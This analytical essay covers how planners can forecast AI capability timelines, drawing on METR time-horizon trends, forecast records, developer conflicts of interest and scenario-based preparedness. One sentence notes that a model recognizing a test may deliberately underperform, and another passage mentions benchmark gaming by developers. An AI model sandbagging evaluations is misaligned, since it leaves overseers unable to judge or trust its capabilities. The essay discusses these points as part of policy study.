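A government racing China wants to know how far behind Chinese models are, but one preparing for AI that can hack into power stations, help design a pathogen or do AI research by itself needs to know when anyone, in any country, will first have such a system. Planners can still use the timing rule to compare this threat date with the date their preparations will be ready, but they have to work in months instead of years.

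### An 18-month preparation

METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were about four months.

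Suppose an institution needs 18 months to prepare for AI with ten times today's time horizon. The 18 months are an assumption, and might cover passing a law, hiring staff and building a secure testing center. A tenfold rise takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, so if the doubling time is *d* months,

slack = 3.3*d* − 18 months.

| Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | −8 months |
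| 4 months | about 13 months | −5 months |
| 196 days | about 21 months | 3 months |

The preparation is in time only if the time horizon takes longer than about five and a half months to double, so it is late if doubling takes 89 days or four months.

METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that limit. METR therefore cannot use these tasks to reliably measure any part of a tenfold rise from 16 hours to 160 hours, or four working weeks.

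A planner can also express the latest safe start as a level of AI capability. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows about 71-fold in 18 months, so an institution that needs 18 months to prepare for 160-hour tasks has to start when AI can complete tasks of just over two hours. With four-month doublings it has to start at about seven hours, and with 196-day doublings at about 23 hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that METR measured a time horizon of nearly five hours for one model in December 2025. At the fastest rate, the institution should have started before then.

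Rapid growth makes some mistakes less serious. Analysts who overestimate today's time horizon by a factor of four put the threat date two doublings too early, which is only six months at the fastest rate. A mistake about the growth rate matters more, since the difference between doubling times of 89 and 196 days moves the date by almost a year.

### The forecast record

AI forecasts have erred in both directions, though few can be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled general forecasters, found that its experts had underestimated AI scores on a standard benchmark of programming ability. In 2026 it said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

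Some experts may also have underestimated AI progress in mathematics. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in the institute's 2025 survey gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 percent. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. He wrote that Anthropic then shortened the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands and the survey's rules count joint work, the 30 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the 81 percent forecast gets 0.04, where lower is better.

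*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI automating coding in 2027 and becoming superintelligent (much better than people at nearly all intellectual work) later that year. When its authors graded the scenario against events, they found that real progress had been slower. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

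But 2027 had never been the team's median estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, says Kokotajlo's median for an explosion in AI capability had already moved to 2028, although 2027 was still his single most likely year, and other members had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower. People who remembered only the title mistook a fast case for a prediction, much as American officials had remembered "1954" and forgotten the assumptions behind it.

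The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Much of the change came from the new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo's estimate moved to around 2030. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier.

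By November 2026, many forecasters were again moving their dates earlier, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal case. A Defense One headline in Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, said superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year". This is an earliest possible date, and a planner who treats it as a likely date will misjudge how much slack the schedule has.

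Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, show a similar reversal. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's 2020 forecast put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 2070, and its 2025 forecast put it roughly five years away. By early 2026 the date had moved later, to about 2033, and in July 2026 the site's list of questions gave October 2032.

Revising a forecast date does not show that the old one was wrong. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, so the record consists of a few resolved questions about tests and many revised forecasts. An older study that Sarma and colleagues cite examined 95 predictions and found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from those in predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction.

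How a forecast defines the event matters as much as the date it gives. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Either could be described as a forecast of "human-level AI", so a reader who mistakes one for the other could be wrong by 69 years.

### Mirror-imaging and machine skills

With AI, mirror-imaging means assuming that machines gain skills in the same order people do, and therefore that a system that fails at something easy for people must be years away from doing something hard for them. Sarma and colleagues describe how a system might write code like an expert and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. In an experiment they cite, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them.

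This threatens a common way of getting warning, in which AI companies hope to spot "precursor" skills before dangerous ones appear. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, pointed out that precursors are not guaranteed to appear first, because a single improvement in training could produce both at once. They also suggested that a language model trained on genetic data might find biological threats that human experts had missed.

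In late 2026, after unexpected advances in cryptography, the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI #197*, thezvi was still waiting for the facts to become clear but warned that AI would keep gaining capabilities in ways nobody had considered. A planner who watches only for a fixed list of skills has the same weakness as a weapons program whose staff track only the critical parameters they thought to name.

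American experience was a fair guide to the pace of Soviet engineering, but the way people progress from beginner to expert is a much weaker guide to the next AI model's abilities. The order in which earlier models gained their skills is more useful, though it may also mislead when developers change their training methods.

### What direct testing adds

Evaluators with access to an AI model can test it during training or as soon as it is ready, so planners can replace many guesses about present capability with measurements.

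Those measurements show the least a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. An institution that relied on the first result would have set a future threat date for a capability that already existed.

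Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing cannot show the most a model can do. They are right that a failed test doesn't prove a skill is absent, but it is still some evidence of absence, as was the failure to find Soviet launch sites in photographs. AI testing has an added complication, because a model that can recognize a test may deliberately do badly.

Testing can also make models look more capable than they are. In a study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from one well-known test 57 percent of the time, which suggests that its developers may have trained it on the questions.

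Testing gives useful warning only if it happens often enough. Suppose a precursor skill appears at a quarter of the time horizon at which AI becomes dangerous. The horizon must then double twice before AI becomes dangerous, which takes about six months if it doubles every 89 days and 13 months if it doubles every 196 days. Evaluators who test every three months may notice the precursor up to three months late. An institution that waits for the precursor before starting an 18-month preparation will be late in either case.

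### Developers forecast their own products

The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet forces. In AI the conflict of interest is more direct, because some of the most influential forecasts come from the companies that build the technology. These companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but they also gain investment and customers if people expect rapid progress, and may gain lighter regulation if people think the dangers are distant.

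Google's leaders have made such claims to investors. According to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on an October 2026 earnings call that AI was already speeding up training and releases. He expected AI's work on its own successors to speed these up further over the next year. He may well be right, but executives have an incentive to sound optimistic on investor calls.

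Developers can also influence the tests. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced a new model's results on the benchmark. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public ranking, and the version it released was substantially different.

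Even people with no wish to exaggerate can misjudge AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19 percent figure is weak evidence of how they affect speed today. But the programmers' misjudgment is a reason for a company not to measure progress toward automated research by asking its staff.

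Planners would still be wrong to discount every claim a developer makes. According to thezvi, METR's report from inside Anthropic largely confirmed what the companies had been saying, and outsiders who had waited for it changed their forecasts late. Outsiders have to check each claim separately, as with Khrushchev's, and AI developers can make that easier. Thezvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to let in some outside evaluators and has published how its models' *perplexity* has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The figures are useful for tracking the speed of progress, but OpenAI produced them itself, and a steady fall in perplexity doesn't show when a particular dangerous skill will appear.

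### Capability and use

A weapon's first test comes before its initial operational capability. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate three stages for AI: when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

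The gap between a new technology's arrival and its economic effects can be long. Productivity rose across manufacturing only two to four decades after American factories began to adopt electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a Danish study found little effect on the labor market through early 2024. Planners who prepare for unemployment may therefore have years between the first capable system and the worst effects, although nobody knows how long the gap would be for AI that can help organizations adopt it.

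The missile precedent can mislead planners about AI security. After a missile's first successful test, a country has to build factories, launchers and bases, but a company can start thousands of copies of an AI model on computers it already has. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model could cause a disaster during training or internal use, before any customer has it. Planners have to measure slack for such dangers to the day the capability first exists, and outsiders may learn about the capability only later.

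### Forecasts that change behavior

Forecasts of AI can help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving and became a target for the chip industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI is near can attract money and researchers, and so bring AGI nearer. If extra investment makes research 20 percent faster, a project that would have taken ten years takes a little over eight.

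A forecast can also delay what it predicts. If companies respond to alarming forecasts by working at half speed for a year, every later milestone slips by six months, and the original date looks too early. Sanctions and sabotage made forecasts of an Iranian bomb hard to score in the same way.

In an arms race, one government forecasts and another responds. With AI, the people who make the forecasts can often change the outcome, so they can give two dates, one for the present course and one for a slower pace. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, because an official can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a particular policy would change it.

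### No single adversary

American analysts could look for a Soviet decision, a Soviet test range and a Soviet factory. For a technology, the threat date is the earliest date among all the organizations that might build it. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of reaching a dangerous capability in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets there is

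1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The real probability would be lower than that if the developers share methods and run into the same obstacles. But it could not be lower than the chance that the leading candidate succeeds, so a forecast about an average company will usually give too late a date.

Forecasts of an Indian or Iranian bomb depended heavily on whether a government would decide to build one. Several companies have already decided to build more capable AI, so planners have less reason to hope that the threat will be avoided because nobody pursues it. The United States could not order the Soviet Union to delay its missiles, but it can regulate AI companies on its own territory, which gives it some control over when the threat arrives.

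### Slow weapons in a fast field

Fast progress in AI also affects the weapons that defense planners are buying now. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe defense planning as an attempt to keep two clocks synchronized, one for the pace of American weapons programs and one for the scientific progress that gives adversaries new options. They expect AI to speed up science while submarines and warheads remain slow to produce. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even a modest modification to a warhead usually takes about a decade.

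Their evidence comes from three fields in which AI brought faster progress than earlier trends implied. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional ones, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Researchers using AI found almost 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the previous rate of 2,500 a year.

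These cases show that a long forecast can fail badly, but not how often, because they were chosen after the breakthroughs had happened and leave out fields where AI disappointed people. METR's trend doesn't show this either. Eleven years of four-month doublings would multiply the time horizon more than eight billion times, which suggests the trend shouldn't be extended over the time it takes to build a submarine.

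Generous and colleagues also argue that AI could make mirror-imaging, or judging what rivals might invent from American research, less reliable. It worked reasonably well while every country depended on the same science and on scarce experts, but a large group of AI agents might find something no American team had thought of. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand candidate methods for breaking codes would cost a few hundred dollars, while one promising idea from a human team might cost a million. They want the national laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where agents would search for such breakthroughs before an adversary finds them. They would also prepare a wide variety of weapons so that no single discovery could defeat them all, and they admit that this could start an arms race.

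Searching with one's own agents is better than relying on imagination, but a rival's agents may find different things. The paper also gives no threat dates or probabilities, so nobody can calculate the slack of the programs it criticizes. The paper calls it a "reasonable guess" that adversaries are, or soon will be, generating and evaluating tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but it cites no evidence that any country does so. Its authors work for the laboratories that would run the new facility. The warning may still be right, but these are reasons to have people with no stake in the laboratories check it.

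### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues think officials should ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures rather than when AGI will arrive. They take defense planning for a war over Taiwan as their model, since planners prepare for that war without first agreeing on its probability. Governments would start with preparations that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff, independent testing and ways to track AI progress. If a measure makes sense only on a short timeline, or only on a long one, they would state that assumption so that officials could review the measure as evidence arrives.

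They also match each kind of policy to a different event.

| Policy | What should set its timing |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | the first demonstration of a dangerous capability |
| Jobs and training | measured economic effects, with support systems built in advance |
| Research and innovation | no forecast date, because the work should continue throughout |

The advice on signals is less settled. The summary recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" for automatic responses. It notes that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years without a large change in policy. The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires officials to hold a review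 by a fixed date but lets them choose the response.

The software trigger would come too late for some preparations. A government that needs 18 months to prepare for AI that meets the trigger has to begin well before then, at one of the lower levels in the timing example. Officials also might not know when AI had reached the threshold, because a project of several weeks is far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

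The report's method also limits the conclusions it can support. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the text, while the human authors directed, checked and revised it, correcting false citations and overconfident claims in the drafts. The report is a broad synthesis of published work, not a systematic review or a new test of forecasters. It mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue, and it does not develop a scenario in which AI stalls.

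### Preparing without a date

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) go further in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They adapt the Pentagon's capabilities-based planning to try to prepare for crises without forecasting which will come or when.

They built a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To keep the scenarios from being too similar, they varied the answers to three yes-or-no questions in each class, such as whether someone intends the harm. A narrow set of scenarios can skew the plans based on it. Twelve of the 15 American planning scenarios of the 2000s concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities drawn from them also emphasized terrorism.

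The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can then choose a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least moderately without severe side effects. A "worst-case" rule counts only the most severe scenarios in which the capability helps and has no substitute.

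In the pilot, governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities the team rated. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single missing capability could make the response fail. Getting institutions to act together and organizing joint international action ranked near the top under almost every rule, but they fell behind when the team counted only measures that could decisively end a crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions to act together qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment qualified in 32 percent.

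These figures illustrate the method and can't guide a budget. The team rated only a fifth of its list, no capability had more than two raters, and the raters were the authors. The method also leaves out probabilities, but the mix of scenarios still implies some. A capability that helps in all seven cyber scenarios and in none of the other 21 scores 25 percent. If the team adds seven more cyber scenarios of the same kind, the score rises to 40 percent, although nothing in the world has changed. The team acknowledges that the makeup of the scenario library acts as a hidden set of weights.

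Mengesha and colleagues identify what governments would need, but they also leave others to work out what any government already has and when to start building the rest. The Pentagon's version has the same weakness. If one missing capability takes three months to build and another takes three years, a planner still needs a range of threat dates to decide which can wait.

### Few cases, chosen for their drama

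Defense history offers a small and uneven sample for reasoning about AI. Writers return to the Soviet bomb and the missile gap because the errors were large and the consequences serious. Most of the forecasts came from one country, many concerned one adversary, and analysts repeated the same mistakes from year to year, so a dozen wrong estimates may amount to one or two independent errors. The same history can also support opposite policies, since people can cite the Soviet bomb of 1949 to argue for hurrying or the missile gap of 1960 to argue for slowing down. Sarma and colleagues add that AGI is unprecedented, which limits the value of any historical analogy.

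The objection rules out some uses of the defense history, such as estimating the probability that an AI forecast is too early or too late. Even studies that deliberately counted nuclear forecasts disagree about which error is more common.

This weakens lessons less when evidence from AI also supports them. The record of AI forecasts is reason enough for planners to ask what a forecast date means, even without the missile gap as a precedent. The timing rule is arithmetic, so it does not depend on precedent. The claim that people with a stake in a threat will exaggerate it has weaker support in AI so far, because some developers' claims about their own speed have held up.

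Cases from outside defense would make a better test. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020 and that the country prepared for it. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the plans had not allowed for its spread by people without symptoms. Comparing threat dates with delivery dates would not have shown that Britain was preparing for the wrong disease.
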